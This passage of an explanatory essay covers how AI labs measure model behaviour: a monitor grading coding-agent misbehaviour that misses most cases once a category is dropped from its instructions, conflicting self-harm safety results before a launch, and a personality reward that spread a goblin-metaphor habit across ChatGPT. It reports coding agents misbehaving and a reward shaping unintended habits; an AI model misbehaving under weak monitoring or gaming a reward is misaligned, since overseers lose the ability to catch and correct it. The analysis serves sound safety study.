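But the grader counts only what its instructions describe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may test for it without publishing the results. The card does report an experiment with a monitor that grades misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. Researchers removed one category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and had it regrade examples of that category. Of the examples that had previously received a 3, 95 percent still received at least a 2, but fewer than half received a 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts graded 3 or 4, so they could have missed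 most of these cases. Like the testers in April 2025, the monitor usually detected a problem, but its signal was too weak to prompt action.

Measurements can also conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August 2026 update, reports results from difficult simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of replies that followed OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7 percent with the June version to 90.1 percent with the new one, though it was still above the May 2026 version's 85.2 percent. Trials with real users showed no increase in bad replies, and OpenAI launched the update while promising to investigate the disagreement. In May 2025 it had committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements even when trials with users looked good.

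### Goblins

OpenAI had a standard for sycophancy but no measurement of it. It did have a measurement for another odd habit, its models' use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors, but no obvious standard. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why that habit began. A single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, and no ordinary test would mark it as a mistake.

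People noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins before anyone counted the mentions. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked the company to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

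The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. Its responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions each as those in the rest of ChatGPT. If the models had just picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

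The researchers then compared responses that mentioned the creatures with responses to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with goblins or gremlins. Training applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the model wasn't using that personality. As in Betley's experiments, a habit learned in one setting spread to others. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own responses as training examples may have reinforced the habit.

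Mentions of goblins were easy to count because they could be found by searching for a word. Once somebody knew which word to look for, OpenAI could also search old responses, which gave it a baseline for a habit that nobody had thought to predict. Flattery has no such marker, since the same sentence of praise can be deserved or undeserved.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees testing that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI published its explanation after Wired reported on the instruction.
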